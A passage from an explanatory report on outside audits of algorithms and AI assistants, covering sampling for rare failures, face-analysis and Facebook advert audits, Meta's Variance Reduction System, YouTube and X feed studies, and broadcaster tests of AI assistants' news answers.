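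The design detected one clear effect, which came from a friend or relative playing down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were both reasonable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when someone did this and in 3.3% when nobody did.

It also shows how easily a smaller test could mislead. One scenario described a man with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In the version with blood results, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in four of eight responses when the man was Black and in one of eight when he was white. A tester who had tried only this patient might have reported racial bias, but a gap that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. In the study's main comparison, the rates were 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients. This doesn't rule out bias, because the results are compatible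 with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

The choice of scenarios matters as much as the number of responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that ChatGPT Health underestimated 52% of emergencies, or 33 responses out of 64. But the 64 responses came from only two scenarios, and one of them, an asthma attack, accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the system made no such error in 128 responses. Including these responses lowers the rate to 17%. Neither figure measures how often the system misjudges real emergencies, because the researchers chose the mix of illnesses. They also made it pick one of four urgency levels, whereas in an ordinary chat it might have given a less definite answer.

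Testers also need to know how much an assistant's answers vary when the question and conditions stay the same. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, asked OpenAI's models 50 health questions three times under each set of conditions. When a model answered the same question twice with web search on, only 17% to 18% of the web pages cited in either answer, on average, appeared in both. So if a tester asks a question once as a man and once as a woman and most of the sources differ, that difference is not evidence that the patient's sex had any effect.

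### How many tests does it take to find a rare failure?

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of uses, and a tester tries n uses picked at random. Each test misses the failure with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a tester to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once in n tests, when it occurs with probability p in each test, (1 − p)^n must be no more than 0.05. So n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the tester needs about 3/p tests.

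Wang and colleagues kept to 150 queries every three hours to respect the companies' limits. An account running nonstop at this pace can send 1,200 queries a day.

| Failure rate | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one | Time for one account | Failures a day in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.5 days | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 25 days | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 250 days | 10,000 |
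| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | nearly 7 years | 1,000 |

So a failure that happens 10,000 times a day could take one tester most of a year to find. The product may not last that long. Pu and colleagues tested two models in ChatGPT in April 2026, and by early August one of them was no longer available there. Fifty accounts could run the same number of tests in five days, but someone would still have to grade 300,000 answers. With a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, about three of those answers would be real failures. If the grader wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, those three would be mixed in with 300 false alarms.

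The calculation also assumes that the tester can draw a random sample of real uses, which outsiders can rarely do. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, explain that researchers who study social media usually choose material by a convenient criterion, such as a hashtag, and may miss part of the conversation. Outsiders also tend to see only the posts that remain after moderation. Such a sample can show what users are exposed to, but not how much harmful material people tried to upload or what share of it the moderators stopped.

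A stress test requires far fewer conversations than random sampling because the tester looks where failures are likely. For example, a parent asking about fever medicine might mention that the child has already had a cold remedy with the same ingredient. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 includes a detail like this, and the assistant overlooks it one time in ten. The failure then occurs in one conversation in 100,000, so a tester who picks conversations at random needs about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A pharmacist who suspects the problem and mentions the remedy every time needs 29 for the same chance.

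However, the pharmacist learns only how often the assistant fails once a parent has mentioned the remedy. To work out how often the failure happens in real use, someone has to multiply that rate by the share of conversations in which the remedy comes up, which only the company's logs contain. Reporting 10% as the assistant's overall rate of dangerous advice would overstate it by a factor of 10,000. Even so, the company now knows how to reproduce the failure and can look up how many parents it affected.

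Outsiders can't practically measure such rates by random testing either. If a tester finds one failure in 300,000 random tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 54,000 and one in 12 million. Estimating it to within about 20% takes roughly 100 failures, and therefore 10 million tests, which would take one account 23 years.

### What ordinary users notice

Together, users try far more inputs than any researcher could. If a failure happens 10,000 times a day and one in 1,000 affected users complains publicly, that makes ten complaints a day. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied 15 cases in which people detected or investigated harmful behaviour in systems they used in daily life. In the most complete cases, someone came across a problem and told others, the group tested possible explanations, and then the company changed the system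 or users found a way around the problem.

In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague. Twitter automatically cropped large pictures for its previews, and the preview showed only the user, who had lighter skin. Another user then put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. McConnell's tie was red and Obama's was blue, so the next test swapped the ties to check whether their color explained the result. The preview still showed McConnell. No researcher was in charge, but these users were changing one detail and keeping the rest the same. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it and had missed the problem.

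Planned audits miss some harms partly because auditors look for the ones they have already thought of. Shen and colleagues describe a company team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". In another case, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate was turning Persian condolences into English congratulations when they were addressed to people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. An auditor who knew no Persian would probably not have tested this.

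The attention a complaint attracts is a poor guide to whether it is true. Small business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to advertise. They organised on its forums, went to court and drew wide publicity, but never proved the claim. Users of Booking.com correctly noticed that a hotel they had given the lowest mark in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10, but hardly anyone else paid attention. Even complaints about the same software can attract different amounts of attention. In 2019, more than a year before the experiments with McConnell and Obama, a Twitter user pointed out a preview that cut off two women's heads and kept two men's, but few people joined in.

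The Yelp and Booking.com claims also needed different kinds of evidence. Anyone could check the Booking.com score by filling in the form. Testing the Yelp claim required comparing businesses that bought adverts with similar ones that didn't. The forums were a poor source for this comparison because owners who had refused to advertise had a reason to post there only if they then lost good reviews. Shen and colleagues distinguish claims that need a comparison from those that a single instance can establish. When Google Photos labelled a user's Black friends as "gorillas", people could conclude that this should never happen without knowing how often it did.

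Users can report only the failures they recognise, and a plausible but wrong dose is much harder to spot than a head cropped out of a Twitter image preview. An assistant's answers are also harder for users to investigate together than those previews were, because each user gets the answer in private and the next person to ask may get a different one.

Some companies have tried to organise this kind of testing themselves. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had asked users to look for problems. The practitioners had trouble recruiting people with the relevant background and guiding them without passing on the company's own blind spots. They also had difficulty turning the reports into numbers. For example, if 95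 of 100 testers see nothing wrong with a caption and the five who object all belong to the group it insults, a majority vote will approve the caption.

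## What have outside audits of feeds, adverts and recognition systems found and changed?

Outside audits have found large errors in face-analysis software and a skew in which users Facebook showed job and housing adverts to, and the companies involved later changed their products. Audits of YouTube and of social media feeds have led to more disagreement and less change. Even when a company acted, it is often hard to tell how much the audit influenced the decision.

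### Face analysis

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. Developers could build it into their own products through an API. The companies' documentation didn't report scores for the gender feature on any existing benchmark. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested all three products on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

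Buolamwini and Gebru collected the portraits because existing test sets contained few dark-skinned people, and especially few dark-skinned women. In one US government benchmark designed to be geographically diverse, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the faces, so a product could misclassify all of them and still score more than 95%. In the new set, darker-skinned women made up 21.3%. A dermatologist graded skin type on a six-point scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru split in the middle into "lighter" and "darker".

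Microsoft's software was wrong on 6.3% of the portraits, Face++'s on 10.0% and IBM's on 12.1%. No product had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but the rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% respectively. The software chose between only two answers, so random guessing would have been wrong half the time on average.

The portraits from African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the photographs were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. The gap remained, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. They were more cautious about the cause, since darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting oneself as a woman, that were rare in the companies' training photographs.

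The companies received the results in December 2017, and The New York Times reported them in February 2018. That August, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the latest versions of their systems and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
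| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

IBM released its new version after 66 days, and the other two companies took just over six months. IBM had meanwhile run its own copy of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, while Raji and Buolamwini counted all of them.

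Bandy treats the follow-up as a demonstration that publishing results and naming the companies can directly improve real systems, and there is decent evidence for this. IBM and Microsoft referred to the first audit when they announced their updates, and all three companies in that audit improved most on darker-skinned women, the group it had drawn attention to. The two companies outside the first audit had the highest error rates in 2018.

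But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we can't estimate the effect of naming by comparing their improvement with that of the named companies. The three named companies cut their error on darker-skinned women by about 22 percentage points on average. If Amazon's rate had fallen from 54% to 31% over the same period, it would have improved just as much without having been in the audit. Kairos is also a poor comparison, because Raji and Buolamwini chose it partly for having responded publicly to the first audit. With only five companies, none picked at random, the study can't prove that naming worked. It provides stronger evidence that the named companies could fix much of the problem within months once they gave it priority.

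The fixes were narrow. Amazon objected that the follow-up tested guessing someone's gender, which is a different task from matching a face to an identity. But in 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, tested 189 algorithms and found large gaps in matching too. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM tried to make its training data more diverse by using Flickr photographs of people who had no chance to consent.

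In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software, and Microsoft promised not to sell its own to the police until there was a federal law on its use. Campaigners had been citing the audits for two years, but the announcements came during the nationwide protests over racial injustice, and the protests probably mattered more. In 2022 Microsoft said it would retire the feature that classified faces by gender.

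### Job and housing adverts on Facebook

The first outside tests of Facebook's adverts covered the audiences advertisers could choose, not which people in those audiences Facebook then showed the adverts to. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, showed that they could buy housing adverts that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". Facebook removed some of these options. When the US housing department later accused the company of also discriminating in how it chose who saw adverts, Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence".

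For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook adverts, which users saw millions of times. They gave the adverts in each comparison the same target audience, so targeting could not explain any difference in who saw them.

An advert's budget was one cause of the gender skew in its audience. The audience for an identical advert ranged from over 55% men on the lowest budgets to under 45% men on high ones. Facebook fills each advertising space on a user's screen by holding an auction among the adverts that could appear there. If advertisers compete harder for women, an advert with a small budget will lose more of the auctions for women and be shown more often to men.

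The content had a much larger effect. Adverts about bodybuilding could reach an audience over 80% male, and adverts for cosmetics an audience over 90% female. Facebook's auction uses an estimate of how likely each user is to respond, so the skew might have arisen because men clicked on the first adverts and the estimates changed as a result. To check, Ali and colleagues made the pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but a program could still read the image. Facebook delivered these blank squares to different audiences depending on the hidden picture. Viewers couldn't have reacted to a picture they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images itself and predicting who would like them.

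Facebook tells advertisers the gender and location of the people who saw an advert, but not their race. Researchers infer race by uploading a list of voters from a state that records it, with all the Black people on the list living in one set of areas and all the white people in another. Facebook's breakdown by location is then also a breakdown by race.

In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for an advert for lumber jobs, 85% female for one for supermarket cashiers, and 75% Black for one for taxi jobs. The audiences for housing adverts varied less, with Black users making up from about 51% to over 72%. Ali and colleagues warn that these figures describe their own adverts, which they had asked Facebook to optimise for clicks, and can't be used to infer how housing or job adverts are delivered in general. But they found the skew even though they had tried only a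 small number of adverts.

The United States sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in June 2022, and the two sides settled the same day. According to the Justice Department, the complaint alleged both that Meta intentionally classified users by characteristics such as race and sex, and that its algorithms affected protected groups differently regardless of intent. An outside audit can support only the second allegation because, as Cen and Alur concede, inputs and outputs don't reveal what the developers intended.

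The housing department had brought its charge before Ali and colleagues published their study, but the study made the charge harder to dismiss. The 2022 settlement came nearly six years after ProPublica's first story. In between, Facebook promised to close loopholes and, in 2019, settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance. It then offered a replacement for one of its targeting tools, which another outside audit found was still biased. The 2022 settlement required Meta to stop using the replacement for housing adverts.

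### What the settlement required, and whether it worked

Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. The expensive part was a new component of its advertising system, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares the people who see a housing advert with the people who could have seen it. For each group g, such as women, Meta calculates

- E(g), the group's share of all the adverts of any kind that the advert's eligible audience saw in the past 30 days
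- D(g), the group's share of the views of this particular advert

The variance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their sign:

V = ½ Σ |E(g) − D(g)|

Suppose women account for 55% of the eligible views but 70% of the views of an advert for a flat. Men then account for 45% of the eligible views and 30% of the advert's views, and V is ½ (0.15 + 0.15), or 15%. This means 15% of the advert's views would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. VRS measures V while the advert is running and adjusts the bids in Facebook's auctions to reduce it. Meta takes users' gender from their profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode.

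Meta had to keep V at or below 10% for race in 81.0% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, and for gender in 91.7% of them. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, reported on compliance every four months. The Justice Department's web page about the case lists five of Guidehouse's reports up to the end of 2024. Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that Guidehouse had confirmed Meta was meeting the standards, and that Meta would extend VRS to job and credit adverts.

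Guidehouse, the outside reviewer of Meta's ad delivery, had only a limited ability to check whether Meta's figures were right, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Meta proposes and pays the reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent, and sends it totals for each advert. The reviewer recalculates the variance from these totals but runs no adverts of its own to test them.

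Imana and colleagues ran two copies of the same advert, one with VRS and one without. Meta doesn't let advertisers turn VRS on or off, but it applies VRS to any advert declared as housing. They therefore took six adverts on other subjects, including a hair product, golf and two universities, and declared one copy of each as housing. Each copy ran for a day on a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 views. With six adverts, three separate audiences and one comparison each for race and gender, there were 36 pairs.

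Without VRS, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs measured. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender needed less correction because its variance was below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs even without VRS.

Imana and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in this result. They couldn't see Meta's figures for E(g), so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of all their VRS adverts, which assumes that VRS does what Meta says. The test is therefore convincing evidence that VRS gives very different adverts similar audiences, but weaker evidence that these audiences have the mix the settlement calls for. Guidehouse has Meta's figures but no test adverts. A reviewer with both could settle whether the audiences have that mix.

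VRS also had drawbacks that the compliance reports don't cover. On average, the copies with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per thousand people reached. In four of six tests with the hair-product advert, both groups saw less of it, including the one VRS was supposed to help. The settlement permits this, which philosophers call levelling down, because the variance depends only on proportions. The variance also counts views rather than people, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times gets a perfect score if the eligible views divide equally between men and women.

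Meta could also meet the targets while leaving most views uncorrected. The settlement exempts 19% of adverts from the 10% limit for race, and Meta may choose which. Imana and colleagues used a sample of political adverts from 2024 as a stand-in and calculated that the largest 19% account for 78.9% of views. They have no evidence that Meta exploits this, and they suggest that the reviewer check. They also tested a simpler method that splits an advert's budget. It reached more people in every group than VRS did and cost the advertiser less.

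Extending VRS to job and credit adverts had very little effect in the researchers' test. Without VRS, Black users accounted for 60–65% of the views of the hair-product advert. That share fell to 43–44% when the researchers declared the advert as housing, but was still 55–60% when they declared it as a job or credit advert. They tested only one advert, on three audiences, but Meta had said that the same system covered all three categories. Meta has a legal target only for housing.

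Upturn's *Evaluating Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025) adds that VRS covers only race and gender, so it does not protect disabled people, for example. Upturn, an American non-profit, is not a neutral party, since two of its staff worked on the 2019 study. Aleksandra Korolova was an author of both that study and the re-test. Such overlap is common in a field where few people have the skills, and the re-test data are public, so Meta or anyone else can check them. The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would run until June 27, 2026.

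### Does YouTube lead people to extreme videos?

Researchers broadly agree that the skew in adverts exists, but they have argued for years about whether YouTube's recommendations draw viewers step by step towards extreme material, the so-called rabbit-hole effect. An early sock puppet study in Bandy's review found something like it in YouTube's search results. Accounts that had watched videos promoting misinformation got more of them, except in searches about vaccines.

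Haroon and colleagues (2023) tested YouTube with 100,000 sock puppet accounts in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. The accounts watched videos from one part of the political spectrum, then followed the recommendations from video to video. YouTube mostly recommended videos that matched the account's politics. The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme along the way, but a growing proportion came from channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories. This increase was greatest for accounts on the far right.

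These channels never supplied more than 2.5% of recommendations, yet 36.1% of the accounts encountered at least one. The two figures are compatible because an account that gets 20 recommendations, each with a 2.5% chance of being problematic, has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. Journalists could accurately report either figure, but readers would get opposite impressions depending on which one they saw.

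Sock puppets watch what they are programmed to watch, so their viewing can differ from that of real people. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2021) used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Viewers of far-right channels were a small and stable share of the people who watched news on YouTube, and they had similar tastes elsewhere on the web. The study found no evidence that recommendations were systematically responsible for this viewing. But browsing records show what people opened, not what YouTube offered them, so they are weak evidence about the algorithm.

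A second study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two methods. Programs replayed real people's viewing histories so that YouTube would treat them as those people. Some programs then kept watching what the person had actually watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to a fixed rule. The difference between the two groups estimates what the recommendations add to the person's own choices. On average, the programs that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material, and the difference was largest for the most partisan histories.

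This is the better design for deciding whether the algorithm or the viewer is responsible, and its result counts against the strong version of the rabbit-hole theory. It doesn't contradict Haroon and colleagues, because YouTube can recommend more conspiracy videos to a far-right viewer than to anyone else and still recommend fewer than that viewer would have found alone. An average can also hide a minority. If recommendations moderated what 999 of every 1,000 people watched and drew the other one into extremism, the average would show moderation, but a service with a billion users would have drawn in a million people.

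The timing of the tests also limits what either side can conclude. In January 2019, after much criticism in the press, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos. The tests with sock puppets and replayed histories came later, so they can't show whether the earlier system led people to extremes, and no outsider can test that system now. The critics may have been right about YouTube in 2018 even if their claims were wrong about the system that researchers later audited.

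### Angry posts on X

Twitter, now X, let users switch from its ranked feed to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Auditors could therefore compare two feeds for the same person at the same moment, which they cannot do on YouTube. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected both feeds from about 800 users in February 2023 and asked them about the posts. Of the political posts in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%.

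Twitter users said that they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked, and that these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger but may have shown people more posts they already agreed with, so it isn't obviously a better feed.

An audit of this kind shows what the ranking promotes, but finding out how that affects people takes an experiment. Piccardi and colleagues published one in November 2025, run on X with the browser extension described earlier. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers saw either more or fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. Their feelings about the other party moved by a little over two points on a 100-point scale, up or down depending on the group. The researchers compare this to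 about three years of change in the American population.

Two points is a small shift for one person, and a ten-day experiment is too short to show whether it lasts. The longer experiment that Stray and colleagues published in 2026 also found a small reduction in hostility. Two experiments with different rankings have now found effects in the same direction, which is stronger evidence than either alone. Also in 2026, Yan and Wu found political differences in the order of comments on TikTok, but did not test whether the order affects people's views.

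It is harder to name any change a platform made in response. The audits of adverts found a skew that American law may prohibit in housing and employment, but no American law forbids a feed to promote angry posts, and X loses nothing obvious by ignoring a finding that its feed does so. Users also have no easy way to act on the results, apart from switching to the chronological feed.

### Which audits lead to change?

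These cases are famous partly because action followed, but the 62 studies in Bandy's review give a broader picture. The number of studies per year rose from one in 2012 to 22 in 2019. Besides studies of discrimination and distortion, Bandy counted seven of misjudgement, in which a system gets something wrong, and five of exploitation, in which it misuses personal data or other people's content. One study of misjudgement found that Google correctly inferred the age of only 17% of the women and 6% of the men who browsed without logging in.

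Outside auditors often fail to find the harm they are looking for, which counts in favour of the method. A study of 350 Dutch users found no substantial differences between their Google results on political and social topics, although many people had feared that personalised search and news would confine users to opinions they already held. Audits of Google News, Facebook's feed and Apple News also found little sign of this effect, but they did find that a few publishers dominate. Three sources supplied 45% of the "Trending Stories" in Apple News. Studies of political bias in Google's results have produced conflicting findings, and the biases they found are small.

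Only one of the 21 studies of discrimination examined a recommender system, Spotify's, where about eight in ten recommended artists were male. One examined language software and one examined the risk scores that courts use, even though those scores had been fiercely debated in public since 2016. Few studies looked at combinations such as race and gender together, which is where *Gender Shades* found the largest errors. Bandy searched mainly for papers in English, and audits that find no problems may be less likely to be published, so audits probably find problems less often than the published record suggests.

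Bandy sorted the audits by what they found rather than by their outcomes. In *AI auditing*, Birhane and colleagues (2024) examined the outcomes of audits by academics, journalists, civil society groups, law firms, consultancies and regulators. They concluded that only some audits lead to the accountability their makers hope for, and that this depends on an audit's design, methods and findings and on the institutions around it.

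The cases here fit that conclusion. The face-analysis audit gave each company a score that could be compared with its rivals' scores, and customers could go elsewhere. Housing advertisers had no comparable alternative to Facebook, and change there required a civil rights law and a government department willing to sue. The audits of X had no competitor's score for comparison and no law behind them. A company can act faster when it audits itself. One study in Bandy's review describes how LinkedIn's engineers built and tested a new ranking of job candidates, which raised the share of searches with gender-representative results from 50% to 95%. LinkedIn then introduced the ranking worldwide.

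Auditors also have to retest a system after the company announces a fix. In 2021 Bandy suggested that future audits test whether Facebook's measures reduce discrimination in advertising or merely hide it. In 2025 Imana and colleagues found that one of those measures reduced the skew for adverts declared as housing, at the advertisers' expense, but barely changed it for those declared as job or credit adverts.

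## What have outside tests of AI assistants found?

Outside tests have found serious errors in AI assistants' answers about news and health, and in the answers Google gives to children. But the published failure rates depend heavily on who judged the answers, what standard they used and how many different questions the testers asked. Outsiders who tested Facebook's adverts could count the men and women who saw each one, but an AI assistant replies with several paragraphs of prose, and somebody has to judge whether they are good enough.

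### How broadcasters graded the news

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, an assistant built around web search. The results are in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU ran the study with the BBC, which had done a smaller one alone six months earlier. The organisers took the questions from what audiences were searching for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They chose the ones that most broadcasters had covered, regardless of difficulty.

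In total, 271 journalists graded 3,062 answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one. The main figures cover only the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, leaving out answers to extra questions that broadcasters had added about local news. On each criterion, the journalist chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

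| Criterion | Answers with significant problems | Lowest broadcaster | Highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing: do the cited pages support the claims? | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Context: would a non-expert understand the answer? | 14% | 4% | 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% | 17% |
| Opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster | 6% | 2% | 15% |
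| Any of these | 45% | 26% | 67% |

Some of the errors are indisputable. Copilot's answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS named Francis as the current pope but also gave the date of his death, more than a month earlier. When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, the answer contained three faulty quotations, two apparently invented and one altered. Other answers were misleading even though their numbers were correct. ChatGPT's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT put the number of extreme weather events that climate change had intensified in 2024 at 25 of 219, which makes the effect look rare. According to the page it cited, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29.

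An answer counted towards the 45% if it had a significant problem on at least one criterion. Gemini had such a problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 30–37% for the other assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be 34%. Gemini's higher rate came mostly from sourcing, where it had significant problems in 72% of its answers and no other assistant had them in more than 24%. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%.

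The study's design probably made Gemini's sourcing look worse than it is in ordinary use. The broadcasters wanted to see how assistants treated their journalism, so they began each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". In 54% of its answers, Gemini attributed claims to a source with phrases such as "according to RTVE", but linked to a different source or gave no link. The EBU suspects that the request, which few ordinary users are likely to write, may have caused this.

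The EBU also counted every answer without a direct link as having a significant sourcing problem, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no direct link. In a toolkit released with the study, the BBC and EBU describe a significant issue as something that could materially mislead the user. A false attribution can mislead in this way, but a correct answer to "Is Türkiye in the EU?" doesn't mislead anyone by lacking a link. The 45% is therefore best read as the share of answers that fell short of a broadcaster's editorial standards. The 20% for accuracy is a better measure of how often the assistants got the news badly wrong.

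### Can publishers judge assistants fairly?

The journalists work for organisations that may lose visitors when people read an assistant's summary instead of an article. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part in the study, is among the Canadian media companies suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The study's foreword calls for publishers to have more control over how assistants use their content and for regulators to consider how prominently assistants display public broadcasters' work, and a high failure rate supports both requests.

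This interest had little influence on the choice of questions, since the organisers drew them from real searches. Parts of the procedure favoured the assistants. Many of the broadcasters normally try to block assistants from reading their websites, but they lifted the blocks for the test. Project teams also checked every significant problem that journalists reported, which could remove false alarms but was less likely to catch errors the journalists had missed.

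Bias could more easily have affected how strictly the journalists graded. Each broadcaster graded about 120 shared answers per language, so chance alone would usually move its total no more than about nine percentage points from the average. The actual totals ranged from 26% to 67%. Some of this variation probably reflects real differences between languages, since the assistants provided links more reliably in English. But the EBU accepts that broadcasters may also have interpreted the scale differently, and it does not report how often two journalists gave the same answer the same grade.

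The journalists also knew that every answer came from an AI assistant. The organisers could have mixed in short answers written by reporters and counted how many of those had significant problems. The EBU concedes that all media organisations occasionally make such errors. Without a human comparison, its figures don't show whether a rushed journalist would have informed readers better.

NPR, the American public broadcaster that took part in the EBU study, has since published a result that favours chatbots. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes NPR's test, which used 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The questions came from researchers at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Six chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers. For four search engines, the relevant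 links on the first page offered only false information in 18 of 120 cases. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context. NPR's interest as a publisher doesn't seem to have decided this result, although the test and judges differed from those in the EBU study.

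### Did the assistants improve?

BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of 362 AI assistant answers in December 2024 and in 37% of 237 answers in 2025. If the answers are treated as independent, the margin of error for the change is about eight percentage points, so the drop is probably more than chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which is within the margin of error. Gemini improved most on accuracy, from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The clearest gain was in separating opinion from fact, where the share of answers with significant problems fell from 12% to 3%.

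Two differences between the BBC's tests bias the comparison in opposite directions. In the second round, coordinating 22 broadcasters meant setting the questions further in advance, so there were probably fewer about fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. But the first round used the paid Enterprise and Pro versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones. It is therefore impossible to tell from the published figures how much of the drop came from better models.

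In response to the first round, an OpenAI spokesperson told the BBC that the company helps ChatGPT's users "discover quality content" through summaries, quotes and links. When the second round was published, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Nine months later, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures when covering an EBU event in Geneva.

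### A news test without journalists as judges

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in February 2026. For 14 days they collected the top stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. An AI model turned each day's stories into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, each about a detail such as a date, a place or a number. Six models each answered all 2,100 questions with web search on, and a program marked the answers.

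The models chose the right option 88% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, and GPT-5 scored 85.0%. These results look far better than the EBU's, but a multiple-choice test can't detect an invented quotation, a missing caveat or a satirical programme cited as fact. The questions were also easier than they look. With search switched off, the models still picked the right option 51–61% of the time, although the events had happened after their training ended. Random guessing among five options would give 20%, so the models must often have inferred the answer from the wording of the question and options, or used general knowledge to eliminate the wrong ones. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test for one day without the options, accuracy fell by 16–17% on average.

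Gemini 3 Flash, which scored highest, also wrote the questions. Every model got the same questions, drawn from BBC articles, but a model may still do better on questions it worded itself. Suzgun and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into small gaps at the top, such as Gemini 3 Flash's lead of less than one percentage point over Grok 4. The BBC's pages are also easy for search tools to find, so the models would probably do worse on stories from smaller outlets.

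Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages, even though the models wrote Hindi fluently. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often gave different details from the original story. Across all languages, more than 70% of the errors happened because the model found the wrong page or no relevant page. When it found the right page, it almost always answered correctly.

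Suzgun and colleagues also changed a detail in some questions so that they rested on a false premise, as might happen when a user misremembers a story. Models that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored 19–70% on these. The worst accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The model that caught the most false premises, 80%, came second on accuracy. The most accurate model caught 59% but came first because it was better at finding the right source. Training an assistant only to question users' premises would therefore fix just part of the problem.

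### ChatGPT Health and 960 responses

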